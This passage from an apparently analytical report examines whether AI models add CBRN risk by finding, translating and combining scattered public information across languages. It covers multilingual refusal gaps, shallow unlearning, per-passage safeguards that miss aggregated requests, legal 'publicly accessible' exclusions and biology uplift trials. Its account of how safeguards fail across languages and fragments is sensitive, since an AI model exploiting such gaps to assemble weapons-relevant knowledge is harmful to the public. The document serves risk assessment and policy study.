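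Treating every language did more damage to facts the model was supposed to keep and to its ability to write in several languages. Skow and colleagues instead developed a way to choose a few languages whose treatment should spread to the rest. Compared with uniform selection, it reduced the remaining access in untreated languages by 8% to 27% but did not eliminate it.

*Multilingual Amnesia* (2026) found that unlearning mostly affects the language in which it is done, with some transfer between similar languages such as English and French. *Evaluating Cross-Lingual Unlearning in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) notes that in earlier studies, removing facts in English typically had limited and inconsistent effects on other languages.

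Unlearning also may not remove any knowledge from a model. Xiang and colleagues found that it left the concepts shared between languages largely intact and mainly changed the later stages, where a model turns those concepts into words. They recovered about half of the supposedly removed knowledge in one model and 90% in another. This kind of unlearning hides knowledge more than it deletes it, so a model may still express that knowledge in a language that nobody tested.

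Invented facts are an imperfect substitute for hazardous ones because real technical knowledge is probably harder to remove completely. A fictional author's birthplace appears in one small dataset, while technical knowledge may appear in thousands of documents, in many forms and several languages.

### How much of this applies to CBRN?

Most of this evidence concerns general harms. The Frontier Model Forum notes that multilingual safety benchmarks tend to cover subjects such as toxicity, hate speech and child safety, with little on CBRN or advanced cyber risks. None of the joint exercise's five categories was CBRN, and *Deep Ignorance* deals with biology, but in English.

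Some evidence suggests that the general results carry over to CBRN requests. Zhang and colleagues found that models which refused one kind of harmful request generally refused the others too, so a single mechanism may produce most refusals. If a model refuses requests about theft or fraud less reliably in some language, it may also refuse more serious requests less reliably in that language. They also found that the unexplained gaps between languages were concentrated in concrete, physical harms such as theft, and were smaller for abstract ones such as discrimination. CBRN requests presumably belong with the concrete harms.

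However, developers add extra safeguards against weapons-related requests. xAI added biological and chemical filters on top of trained refusal, so a test of refusal alone would understate the protection for those subjects. Whether these filters work equally well in every language is still unknown and can't be determined from the general benchmarks.

### One passage at a time

A safeguard could work perfectly in every language and still miss the mosaic effect, because most safeguards evaluate one passage at a time. In the earlier camera example, the owner asks which grease hardens with age, then how long a certain spring should be. Answering is the correct decision for each question, so a more accurate classifier would make the same decision with more confidence.

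Filtering and unlearning can both miss hints like the scattered distances that let a model name the city in the earlier experiment. The filter in *Deep Ignorance* assesses each document separately, so it keeps two harmless documents even if they would be sensitive together. Unlearning starts from a list of things to forget, and nobody would put a harmless fact on that list.

A stricter safeguard could refuse to provide any piece of information that might contribute to something dangerous, but it would also turn away students, engineers and doctors with legitimate reasons to ask. If 100,000 people ask about a harmless fact and one of them intends to misuse it, refusing everyone is the wrong decision 99,999 times, and the one person with bad intentions might find the fact elsewhere.

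Context can help distinguish harmful messages from harmless ones when the wording is identical. In an example from Sabadin and colleagues, a message asks a child to keep a conversation secret from a parent. An older sibling planning a surprise present might send it, and so might a dangerous stranger. Only the sender, the recipient and the rest of the conversation distinguish the two cases. Sabadin and colleagues know of no public dataset with such pairs for grooming, coercion or scams in any language, so researchers can't yet measure how well automated systems tell them apart.

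For AI models, the equivalent is to monitor whole conversations or accounts. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a company can monitor how people use a model kept on its own servers, but not how they use a copy they have downloaded. Companies don't always say publicly whether they do this monitoring. In its account of Grok 4, xAI describes filters that reject certain classes of request, but doesn't mention monitoring across conversations or accounts. It may still do so, since developers have reasons to keep such measures private.

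Wider monitoring would raise the same difficulty courts had with the mosaic theory, so the monitor would need some idea of which combinations matter. It would also have to follow a subject across languages and examine the conversations of many people who have done nothing wrong.

The limit is less serious when the model itself combines the information, because the finished answer is a single passage that a classifier can judge as a whole. If the user writes in English, the answer will normally be in English too, even if every source was in another language, and safeguards are most developed in English. In that case, weak refusals in other languages matter less than the test results might suggest. A beginner who needs the model to put everything together is therefore easier to stop than an expert who needs only a few missing pieces.

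## Does "it is already public" settle the matter?

If people can find, understand and use information about as easily without a model, a safeguard that stops the model from providing it protects nobody. This is the basis for the common argument that a model adds no risk by providing information that is already public. The argument is much weaker when "public" means only that the pieces exist somewhere, in several languages, and nobody has put them together.

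### The argument at its strongest

Suppose someone asks a model which film their camera takes, and the first search result gives the same answer. Without the model, they would need a few more seconds to find it. If the fact were dangerous, a refusal would delay a malicious person by the same few seconds and inconvenience everyone else who asked.

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, offer a careful way to test such claims. They were writing about models that anyone can download, and they divide the assessment of a possible misuse into six steps:

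1. Identify the threat, including who would misuse the model and with what resources.
2. Describe the risk that exists without the model.
3. Describe the defences that already exist.
4. Look for evidence that the model adds risk beyond that level.
5. Consider how easily society could defend against the added risk.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

One of their examples is a model that only duplicates an existing risk by providing biological information available on Wikipedia. They applied the framework to seven studies of misuse and found six incomplete, including the one on biosecurity. They add that an incomplete study isn't necessarily wrong, but it doesn't show by itself that the risk has increased. It also doesn't show that the risk has stayed the same.

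In *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*, Peppin, Reuel and colleagues (2024) reviewed the published research on biology and concluded that the models then available did not meaningfully increase the risk of an attack compared with internet access alone. They also quote a US national commission on biotechnology, which found in January 2024 that language models "do not provide new information" beyond what is on the internet. The two papers are not fully independent, since Kapoor and Bommasani co-wrote both. Some of Peppin's other co-authors work for Cohere and Mistral AI, which develop models and have a stake in how regulators see the risk.

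Both papers are also old for this field. Peppin and colleagues reviewed trials of models such as GPT-4 and Claude 3, and by February 2026 *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) had reported substantial gains for novices on computer-based tasks. It was fair to call the evidence weak in 2024, but that assessment is of little use for judging current models.

Even in 2024, the framework did not treat "people could already do this" as decisive. Kapoor and colleagues also applied it to fake sexual images of real people, which photo-editing software had long made possible. They still judged the marginal risk from open models to be considerable, partly because non-experts could now make the images much more easily. By the same reasoning, a model could add risk by making public information much easier to use.

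### Five meanings of "public"

Much of the disagreement comes from people using "public" in different senses. The camera repair described earlier, which needs a Japanese service sheet, a German newsletter and a Portuguese post, illustrates five of them.

| Meaning | In the camera example | Does the owner's language matter? |
|---|---|---|
| It exists | A library holds the service sheet and anyone may look at it | No |
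| It can be found | The owner can discover that the sheet exists and where to get it | Yes, a lot |
| It can be read | The owner can understand the Japanese text | Yes, though free translation software helps |
| It has been assembled | Someone has already joined the three documents into one guide | Indirectly, since nobody can include a piece they couldn't find or read |
| It can be put to use | The owner can carry out the repair | Hardly at all |

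The Wikipedia example is persuasive because it satisfies all of the first four meanings. An encyclopedia article exists, is easy to find, and is often in the reader's language, and its editors have already selected and organised the material. The example is therefore a poor guide to cases where the same facts are spread over six obscure documents in four languages.

The commission's statement relies only on the information already being public. It could be correct even if a model increases risk, because a model that provides nothing new might still save someone months of searching. Small gains in finding each fact can also multiply, as in the earlier calculation with six facts.

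People who worry about models usually worry that they will help someone find and assemble public information. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) accepts that information relevant to weapons is already on the internet, but adds that models let novices reach it and put it in context faster than internet searches alone. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) argues that the internet is full of contradictory and misleading material, and that a website can't help someone who runs into difficulty halfway through an unfamiliar process. A sufficiently advanced model might pick out the reliable sources and then answer questions as the work goes on.

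These positions are compatible. Every fact may be on the internet, as a sceptic says, even if few people could find the facts and sort the good from the bad, as Anthropic says. The judge in the *Progressive* case drew a similar distinction between scattered disclosures and a finished article.

How much a model adds therefore depends on who is asking. A specialist in old Japanese cameras already knows which documents exist and which contain mistakes, so that person can find nearly all the information that is available. A beginner can find much less of it, which is a good reason to start, as Kapoor and colleagues do, by identifying the people who might misuse the model.

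### What translation software already does

Because free machine translation is available, models deserve less credit for making foreign documents readable. Someone with a Japanese service sheet can paste it into a translation tool and get a rough English version without a chatbot. A model may make fewer errors or explain an unclear passage better, and only that improvement counts as its contribution.

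Translation software is less help with finding documents, because it works only on text that someone already has. The owner could translate search terms into Japanese, but would first have to guess that Japanese was worth trying, and then find the words that Japanese repairers use. Even Tatsuya Amano missed most of his own Japanese papers when he searched for their English titles. A model that searched in many languages without being told to could make such documents easier to find.

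But models are still weak at this, as tests by Lu and colleagues showed. So free software already provides much of the benefit in reading untranslated material, and models provide only part of the possible benefit in finding it. For now, the uplift specifically from language is probably smaller than one would expect from the amount of untranslated material.

Combining the documents is mostly a separate matter from translating them. Once someone can read them all, combining them is much the same task whether they were written in one language or five. A model may help a great deal with that task, but it would also help if all the documents were in English.

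### How legislators have written the argument down

California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, requires the largest AI developers to publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risks. According to the unofficial copy of the law in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), these risks include a model giving expert-level help with a CBRN weapon, if the incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The definition excludes risks from information that is already "publicly accessible in a substantially similar form", as long as the place where people can get it isn't itself a foundation model (a general-purpose AI model trained on broad data).

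SB 53 is mainly about transparency, so the exclusion affects which risks developers have to assess and report. It does not decide what a model may tell its users. A developer that treats a kind of help as already public might leave it out of the public summary of its risk assessments.

An earlier California bill, SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed, used a different test. *Guide to SB 1047* quotes the bill's exclusion for information that is "reasonably publicly accessible by an ordinary person" from sources outside the models the bill covered. The words "ordinary person" made the reader's abilities part of the test, so an obscure document in a language few Californians read might not have qualified as public.

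The answer depends on which tools the ordinary person may use. One participant in the online discussion *My takes on SB 1047* argued that ordinary people could use AI models the bill did not cover, and that these models already made nearly all existing information accessible. On that reading, a developer would have been responsible only if its model had done something close to original intellectual work. Free translation software would also count, making most foreign documents readable, though not necessarily easy to find.

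New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, the official text, contains the same exclusion as California's law, word for word. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), a law firm's summary, says the amended act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Another firm's summary, Davis Polk's *New York joins California regulating development frontier AI models*, shortens the exclusion to information that is "otherwise publicly accessible". This omits the condition about form, which matters most for scattered sources, so a developer that relied on the summary might exclude more than the law allows.

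The European Union took another approach in its code of practice, which developers can voluntarily follow to comply with part of the EU's AI Act. In the copy on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page, CBRN risk includes "significantly lowering the barriers to entry for malicious actors", with no exception for public information. A model that provided nothing new could therefore still fall under this definition if it made existing information much easier to find, combine or use.

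| Text | Status | Treatment of public information | Can another AI model count as the existing source? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (California) | Vetoed | Excluded if an ordinary person could reasonably access it | Yes, if the bill did not cover that model |
| SB 53 (California) | Enacted in 2025 | Excluded if accessible in a substantially similar form | No foundation model counts |
| RAISE Act (New York) | Amended version takes effect in January 2027 | Same as SB 53 | Same as SB 53 |
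| EU code of practice | Voluntary | No exception in the definition of CBRN risk | Not applicable, though downloadable models affect the security duties |

### Does a synthesis count as "substantially similar"?

Suppose a model gives the camera owner a complete English repair guide based on the Japanese sheet, the German newsletter and the Portuguese post. Every fact in the guide is publicly accessible, but no public source contains the guide itself. If the guide were about a weapon, a developer would have to decide whether the exclusion in SB 53 applied.

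The argument that it does apply rests on the word "information". Anyone may look up each measurement and instruction, and a faithful translation carries the same information as the original. The law refers to "a source", but courts often read a singular noun to include the plural, so three sources might also qualify.

The opposing argument depends on the word "form". The legislators could have stopped at "publicly accessible", so the extra words presumably require more than accessibility, and three documents in three languages bear little resemblance to one finished guide. The definition of catastrophic risk also refers to expert-level assistance, which is broader than information. When a model works out why a particular user's repair has failed, there may be no public document that resembles its answer.

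The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection came close to this question but did not answer it in *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), its analysis for a September hearing. The committee quoted advice that policymakers should focus on risks beyond those from earlier technologies such as search engines, and explained that a search engine might direct someone to information, while a model can "synthesize that information" and guide the user. This suggests that the committee saw synthesis as part of what makes models different. But the analysis also lists the exclusion among changes made in response to opponents, so the final wording may be a compromise that nobody designed with synthesis in mind.

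The most natural reading is that a plain translation is substantially similar to its original, but a guide that required someone to choose between sources and resolve contradictions is not. A bundle of three translated documents falls somewhere in between. The official texts don't settle the point, because neither statute defines the phrase and the committee's analysis, which is not a court ruling, doesn't discuss translation or scattered sources. New York's act assigns its implementation to an office in the state's Department of Financial Services and includes a section on rulemaking, so that office may be able to clarify the phrase.

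Developers will usually be the first to decide what counts as already public. SB 53 lets them set their own thresholds for dangerous capabilities. It forbids materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but not statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. A developer could therefore honestly treat a synthesis of public sources as public and leave it out of the risk assessment. The law requires developers to list the languages each model supports, but its risk assessment rules do not require tests in those languages.

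Checking whether something is public can also be difficult, because a developer would have to search in the relevant languages. Publishing the evidence is risky too, since a report that named the source would direct readers to it. SB 53 partly addresses this second problem. It lets developers redact material to protect public safety if they describe and justify the redaction as far as safety permits and keep the full version for five years, so they could record the evidence without publishing it.

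### When other models set the baseline

A developer can also argue that its model adds nothing beyond what other models provide, regardless of what is on the internet. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) describes the Beam model's marginal contribution to biological weapons capability as "immaterial relative to the open-weight baseline". This compares Beam with models that people can already download, so it does not show how much Beam adds beyond a search engine and a translation tool.

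For a single release, it makes sense to compare the model with those already public. Withholding a model prevents little if people can download one that is just as capable. Similar reasoning appears in the EU code, which exempts a model from its security commitment if a more capable one is already available for download.

Comparing each new model with what was already possible can hide a large change over several releases. Suppose 40 in 100 amateurs can repair a camera with ordinary tools, and each of four successive models raises that number by five. Each developer can truthfully report that its model enables only five more amateurs in 100 to make the repair, but no single assessment shows the total increase of 20.

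Under SB 53 and the RAISE Act, a foundation model can't serve as the existing source of public information, so a developer could not exclude a synthesis by pointing out that a rival's model produces the same one. The wording does not make clear whether a model's answer would count as a public source if someone copied it onto an ordinary website.

Kapoor and colleagues allow different baselines, including closed models and hypothetical ones, as long as assessors state which they use. For cross-lingual aggregation, a comparison with search and translation software would show what AI models have changed, while a comparison with existing models would show what one more release would change.

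### Is practical skill the real bottleneck?

Another objection is that, although models make information easier to find and combine, information was never the main obstacle. Peppin and colleagues point out that gathering information is usually an early stage of a long process that also requires materials, equipment and practical skill. They cite estimates that only about 30,000 people worldwide have the necessary skills and access to materials. Kapoor and colleagues likewise suggest that access to information may not be a major barrier, and that measures aimed at later stages may be more effective.

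This objection is separate from the claim that the information is already public, because it would hold even if the information were secret. The two can even conflict, since public documents largely lack tacit knowledge and a model that could teach it would provide something not already public.

In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, written for the American research institute RAND, Brent and McKelvey (2025) use past cases to identify what makes goal-directed technical projects succeed. They argue that language models can describe these elements in words, so a motivated person with good written guidance needs less hands-on training than sceptics assume. In their view, safety assessments that treat tacit knowledge as a barrier create a false sense of security. They conclude that models available in 2024 could already guide a motivated person.

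Brent and McKelvey's argument has two weaknesses. People who succeeded with little training show that success is possible, but far more people may have tried and failed. They also tested the models through conversations, which can show that instructions are accurate but not that a beginner could follow them. For example, an experienced repairer could perfectly describe how to seat a tiny spring, and most readers might still bend it.

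Part of the dispute is about what "tacit" covers. Anthropic uses it both for skills that are hard to put into words, such as recognising a subtle visual cue, and for practical wisdom left out of the written instructions. A model could easily pass on the practical wisdom if it had learned it somewhere. It would probably have more trouble teaching the skills, although a model that can examine photographs might help a beginner see what went wrong.

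Existing tests mainly measure knowledge that can be written down. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes a set of multiple-choice questions whose answers are meant to be obscure to outsiders. Some require knowing people in the field, and others require having tried the work. All the models tested scored above 63%, the benchmark for a PhD-level expert at the 80th percentile, but none scored above the 80% that experts reached by consensus. These results support Brent and McKelvey on unwritten tips, but they are weak evidence about manual skill because multiple-choice questions can only test knowledge that someone has put into words.

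Laboratory evidence on this point was still thin in 2025. In 2024, Anthropic ran a pilot with eight people and fairly basic laboratory tasks, and saw no uplift from its model. Everyone did surprisingly well, including those with only the internet. Anthropic stressed how small the study was, but took this as a hint that tacit knowledge may be less of a bottleneck than many people think. If that is right, the baseline is higher than sceptics assume, and in harder tasks more people may be held back mainly by missing information, so a model that supplied it would matter more.

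Language makes little difference to manual skill, since a clumsy repairer can bend a spring whatever language the instructions are in. It could matter more for practical wisdom. A trick that English-speaking repairers pass on only by word of mouth might be written down in a Portuguese newsletter. Someone who reads only English would take it for tacit knowledge until a model found and translated the newsletter. This is speculative, but some of the skill that sceptics count as a separate barrier could turn out to be information in a language the person can't read.

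## What have uplift studies measured so far?

Trials published in 2026 found large gains from AI models on written biology questions, and smaller, less certain gains in laboratory work. None of the three main trials varied language or reported whether participants used foreign sources, so they provide little direct evidence about cross-lingual aggregation. They measured the overall benefit of using models, which would include any benefit from other languages.

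### Eight weeks in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes what was then the largest public trial of whether models help beginners with laboratory work. The 153 participants had little or no laboratory experience, and four-fifths of them were undergraduates. The researchers randomly assigned 76 people to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet plus models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the developers' safety classifiers switched off.

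Participants could attend 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory. They worked on five tasks that used low-risk materials but together imitated a workflow that raises security concerns. Each task had a goal but no instructions, and participants had to pick their materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. They could attempt each task as often as they liked. The staff who assessed the results did not know which group had produced them.

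The trial's main measure, chosen in advance, was whether participants completed a core sequence of three tasks. Four of the 77 people with models did (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%), a difference too small to show whether the models helped or hindered.

The group with models did slightly better on the individual tasks, with a higher success rate on four of the five. The largest gap was 68.8% against 55.3%, which narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. The gap on that task was significant among people who attended at least 35 sessions. The group with models also succeeded at that task about six days sooner.

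Because so few people finished the harder tasks, Hong and colleagues pooled all five tasks in one statistical model. They estimated that access to AI models made success at a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. If 20% of beginners would succeed at a task without a model, the central estimate implies that 28% would succeed with one, with an interval from 15% to 52%. They estimated an 85.5% probability of any gain. The researchers chose this analysis after seeing the results, so it is weaker evidence than the main test would have been with more successes.

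The trial was too small for the difficulty of its tasks. The researchers had assumed that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the model group would complete the core sequence. At the internet group's actual success rate, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The main result therefore rules out very little, though the pooled estimate suggests that a gain of more than about 2.6 times is unlikely.

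The Frontier Model Forum helped pay for the trial and had a representative on its advisory board, which authorised publication. Funders advised on parts of the design but had no authority over it.

### Eight sets of computer-based tasks

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* reports a much larger gain for 57 novices who worked only on computers. Ten people without science backgrounds answered most of the written questions, alternating between having models and having only the internet. The other 47 had science or engineering backgrounds and some programming experience. They did longer coding and design tasks, each working either with models or with only the internet. Time limits ranged from 1.5 to 13 hours.

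The control group could use ordinary web search but had to avoid AI-generated summaries in the results. The other group could use several models, compare their answers and request long research reports from a model that searched the web.

Novices' accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17% when they used models, so correct answers became between three and four times as common, though most answers were still wrong. The headline figure of "4.16 times more accurate" (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87) is an odds ratio. Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, and they grow faster than the chance itself.

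Novices with models also outscored experts on three of the four question sets that had an expert comparison. The experts, who worked without models, had 15 to 30 minutes for each question, while the novices had at least an hour and a half. Some of the novices' advantage may therefore come from the extra time.

Although about 83% of the participants with models tried to check the models' output, models working alone did better than novices using them on most question sets. A model's test score is therefore a poor estimate of what a novice will achieve with it.

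The sample limits how far these results apply. Ten people produced most of the answers to the written questions, so a few unusually able or persistent people could have affected the result. Some participants had experience testing models or writing prompts, which most novices lack. Participants also knew whether they had access to a model, which may have affected how hard they tried.

### Written plans

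In the July 2026 trial by Gupta and colleagues, participants wrote plans in response to fictional scenarios. Outside the nuclear domain, they had to have taken at least one relevant college course but not completed a degree in the field. The first planning session lasted six hours. Experts then scored the plans without knowing which participants had used a model.

The researchers counted a gain as material uplift only if it was statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons and equaled at least 10% of the scoring scale. It also had to appear both when people wrote a plan from scratch with a model and when they used one to improve an existing plan. The model met these criteria in one of the four CBRN domains. Smaller gains in the other three could have been real without counting as material.

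Experts also rated the models' instruction, judging it expert-level or better in 19% to 69% of cases, depending on the domain. Expert-level instruction was much more common than material uplift. Good instruction adds little if people do nearly as well with a search engine or can't use the advice.

Most of the team worked for Amazon, which used the results to decide how to release a model. In response, the developers changed the model's training and content filters, and the researchers report that the model no longer exceeded the thresholds when they retested it. Nobody carried out any plan, so the scores measure what experts thought would work.

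### Earlier trials and newer models

Gupta and colleagues also summarise earlier trials by RAND, OpenAI, Anthropic, and Romero-Severson and colleagues. They name the wrong lead author for the computer-based study and give two inconsistent descriptions of OpenAI's trial, so their summary should be read with some caution.

| Trial | Participants | Reported result |
|---|---|---|
| RAND, 2024 | 15 teams | No significant difference between internet access alone and internet access with a model |
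| OpenAI, 2024 | 50 experts and 50 students | At most a mild gain, not significant after correction for multiple tests |
| Anthropic, 2024 | 30 experts | No significant gain |
| Anthropic, 2025 | 8 to 10 people per group | 2.53 times the control result with Claude Opus 4, and 1.70 times with Claude Sonnet 4 |
| Romero-Severson and colleagues, 2025 | 10 people in a laboratory | A trend in favour of the model, in a trial too small to confirm it |

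The 2024 results are now mainly of historical interest because they come from older models. RAND's trial, for example, used models from the summer of 2023. Later trials tended to find larger gains, which is consistent with models improving, but the participants, tasks and scoring also changed. The table therefore can't show how fast uplift has grown.

Small trials can also produce large ratios by chance. With eight to ten people in each group, one or two unusually good participants can change the average considerably. Hong and colleagues describe the earlier laboratory studies, including work by Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute, as very small, short or both.

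Both February 2026 trials used models from mid-2025, which are now several generations old. Some of the newer evidence comes from tests of the models themselves. The biosecurity group SecureBio tested an OpenAI model from June 2026 with OpenAI's filters for biological risk switched off, and its *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* found the model highly capable on all of the group's biology benchmarks. Such tests show what a model can do, but the laboratory trial suggests that beginners may turn only part of that ability into results.

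Developers also publish overall judgements of risk. In its June 2026 *System Card* for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic concluded that the model, without safeguards, "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". In its September 2026 *System Card* for Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic judged that the model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background to make a known chemical or biological weapon. Anthropic thought the model still could not replace the rare expertise needed to develop a new one, though it was somewhat uncertain.

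These judgements draw on automated tests as well as tests with people, so they are not directly comparable with the result of a single trial. But they suggest that "modest benefit", a fair description of how much mid-2025 models helped in the laboratory, may already understate how much the strongest models of late 2026 can help.

### What the trials report about language

The three main reports on these trials contain almost no information about which languages the participants could read, whether the control group could use machine translation, or whether anyone used sources in other languages. A reader would need these details to learn anything about cross-lingual aggregation from the trials.

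| Study | Participants' languages | Machine translation for the control group | Use of non-English sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hong and colleagues | Enough English to follow technical and safety instructions; other languages not reported | Not reported | Not reported |
| *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported |
| Gupta and colleagues | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported |

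Hong and colleagues come closest to defining the baseline. They list the kinds of website the control group could use, such as search engines, online textbooks and video sites, and the kinds the researchers blocked, such as email and chat rooms. Translation tools appear on neither list. The researchers blocked all the AI tools they knew of that use language models, but it is unclear whether that included translation websites.

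In the other two trials, the control group had ordinary web search and could probably use a free translation service. Gupta and colleagues asked registrants about their citizenship but don't report which languages the participants spoke.

These gaps probably had little effect on the results. As far as the reports show, the tasks required no foreign-language sources, and beginners in Massachusetts had plenty of English material on standard laboratory methods. But if a task depended on a document available only in another language, whether the baseline included translation tools would matter a great deal.

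Models may also have drawn on training text in other languages. When a model answers in English from memory, the user can't tell which language the relevant text was in. The measured gains already include any such help. It is probably a small part of them, because so much English material covers these subjects, but none of the trials can separate it from the rest.

The researchers already hold records that could answer some of these questions. Hong and colleagues kept chat logs and search histories. The computer-based study collected participants' notes, their queries to models and the research reports that models wrote for them. Gupta and colleagues have records of 6,829 conversations with their model.

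Researchers could search these records to count how often participants opened a foreign page, translated a passage or received an answer that cited a non-English source. This would need no new participants, and the count could be published without naming any source or language. It would not measure how much those sources helped, and a trial that is unlikely to detect even a doubling of the odds could hardly isolate the part of any effect due to language.

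### When everyone receives the key paper

In a result directly relevant to aggregation, people with models in the computer-based study did better than people without them on seven of the eight sets of tasks, but not on the longest, which took up to 13 hours. On that task, the control group averaged 0.582 and the group with models averaged 0.534, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* reports that the researchers gave every participant the published paper on which the task was based. It describes the exercise as closer to "paper interpretation with or without LLM assistance" than to a literature search. The researchers think supplying the paper probably reduced the uplift they could measure.

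In the earlier camera example, this would be like giving every owner an English copy of the Japanese service sheet before the test began. The test could still show whether a model helps people follow the sheet, but not whether it helps them discover that the sheet exists, find it and combine it with the other documents, because the researchers would already have done much of that work.

Finding the paper may well have mattered. The researchers tested four models on their own, giving them web access but not the paper. Two refused most of the prompts, but the models that answered found relevant literature consistently. A novice with such a model might therefore have found the paper, or something equally useful. Nobody knows how many people in the control group would have found it with a search engine.

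The missing uplift could have other explanations. Only 15 people did the task, and the researchers accidentally left out part of the instructions in the version for human participants. The group with models did better on one of the six parts and worse on three, which could easily be due to chance with so few people. Repeating the task with more people, half of whom would not receive the paper, would test the researchers' explanation.

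In most of the other computer-based tasks, participants had to look for their own sources, so the gains on those tasks may come partly from aggregation. Participants with access to models listed about 0.4 more sources per answer, after adjustment for differences between participants and questions. But a longer list doesn't show that someone combined the sources, or even read them, since a model can supply the references.

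The laboratory trial offers a more useful hint because its participants also had to work out what to do themselves. In one task, the researchers recorded when people first asked for materials and when they first asked for the correct ones. The group with models made its first requests sooner, but the two groups asked for the correct materials at similar rates. The models often gave wrong details for this task, which limited the benefit of finding answers faster.

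### Why written and laboratory results differ

Part of the apparent gap between 4.16 and 1.42 arises because the first figure compares odds, while the second compares chances of success. In the laboratory task with the largest difference between groups, 68.8% of people with a model succeeded, compared with 55.3% of those without one. The chance of success was therefore 1.25 times as high with a model, and the odds were 1.78 times as high.

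If 20% of beginners can do a task without a model, an odds ratio of 4.16 would raise that to about 51%, or 2.5 times as many people. This is just inside the laboratory trial's interval, which ends at 2.62. If only 5% can do the task without a model, the same odds ratio would make success about 3.6 times as likely, which is well outside the interval. The two studies may therefore conflict less than they appear to, depending on how hard the task is.

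The control group's success rate also limits how large an uplift ratio can be. More than half of the internet group succeeded at one laboratory task that the researchers had expected to depend on tacit knowledge, so even a model that enabled everyone to succeed could have raised that rate by a factor of only 1.8. Controls answered about 5% of the written questions correctly, so a much larger ratio was possible there.

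The remaining difference probably comes from the tasks themselves. An expert has already written the test question in technical language, and a beginner can give the whole question to a model. In a laboratory, the beginner has to notice that something looks wrong, decide which details matter and describe them. Hong and colleagues suggest that novices may not know what to ask next or recognise a bad answer.

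The participants' behaviour partly supports this. About 40% of those with access to models never uploaded an image to one. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single model, perhaps because a video can show a movement that is hard to describe. Between the second and eighth weeks, participants with models came to find them less helpful, while those without increasingly believed that a model would have helped. However, neither uploading more images nor using models more heavily predicted success in the one task where the researchers could check.

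Mistakes can also do more damage in a laboratory than on a written test, because a wrong choice of material can waste days of work, while a wrong answer affects only one question. The core sequence required success at three tasks, so help with one could not make up for failure at another. The group with models had a lower success rate on only one of the five tasks, the one in which models often gave wrong details.

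Written tasks do not always show large gains. Gupta and colleagues also tested written work but found material uplift in only one domain. Their participants wrote plans, which have many connected parts, and had hours to research them with a search engine. The scenarios also settled several of the main choices in advance, which may have removed some of the work a model could have helped with. The studies also used different models and scoring rules, so the reason for the difference in results remains uncertain.

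Progress on intermediate laboratory steps may be the most informative measure of uplift from cross-lingual aggregation. People with access to models were ahead at 21 of the 22 steps that Hong and colleagues tracked, even though they were no more likely to complete the core sequence. Better access to foreign-language documents would mainly help with information, so it should affect steps such as choosing a method or the right materials before it affects finished work. A trial that counted only finished work could miss these earlier effects.

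## How could a study isolate the effect of language?

Researchers could isolate the effect of language by giving some people a model and others none, then limiting half of each group to English sources and letting the other half use sources in any language. No public trial found so far has done this. The design is standard, but the effect of language may well be small compared with the overall benefit of having a model, and detecting a small effect requires far more participants than uplift studies usually have.

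### What published guidance covers

The Frontier Model Forum comes closest to asking for such a study. Its brief calls for baselines that show what people can find with web search and reference works in the language under test. A Portuguese repairer searching in Portuguese finds different material than an English speaker searching in English, so the same answer from a model could help one a lot and the other not at all. The Forum also recommends that native speakers with technical expertise help design and grade the tests, though it acknowledges that such people are scarce. It wants results reported by language because an average can hide a large gain that occurs in only one.

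These baselines suit a person who works in one language other than English. Cross-lingual aggregation also concerns people who read only English and might gain from documents in other languages. For them, the baseline has to include those documents and the ordinary tools for finding and translating them.

General advice on uplift studies is useful but covers language in less detail. RAND's *Preliminary suggestions for rigorous GPAI model evaluations* (2025) collects suggestions for every stage from design to documentation. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) draws on fields such as medicine and psychology to set out 33 guidelines, which include checking participants' language skills. Nobody has yet tested whether following the whole set produces better studies.

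*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a reporting standard of 28 criteria for developers who publish tests of chemical and biological risk. The criteria cover the threat, how the test was built and graded, how the developer drew out the model's abilities, the model's scores, the comparison scores and the interpretation. STREAM applies to automated tests and offers only preliminary advice on uplift studies. Its summary checklist has no item about language, so a developer could probably satisfy the checklist with an English-only test without disclosing the test's language.

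Developers already omit details that the standard does cover. In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) checked reports on three leading models from spring 2025 against STREAM, which all three researchers had helped to write. Seven of the criteria went unmet in every report, including giving an example question and stating what result would have overturned the conclusion.

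Small changes to a test can affect whether it shows a difference between models. OpenAI gave two of its models laboratory troubleshooting questions in an easier format, and both scored 59%. In the harder format that the test's designers recommended, the newer model scored 44% and the older one 35%. Translating a test also changes it, and could hide or create a difference in the same way.

### A comparison of four groups

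Suppose researchers randomly assign participants to four groups and ask everyone to repair an old camera using instructions scattered across documents in several languages. The success rates below are invented.

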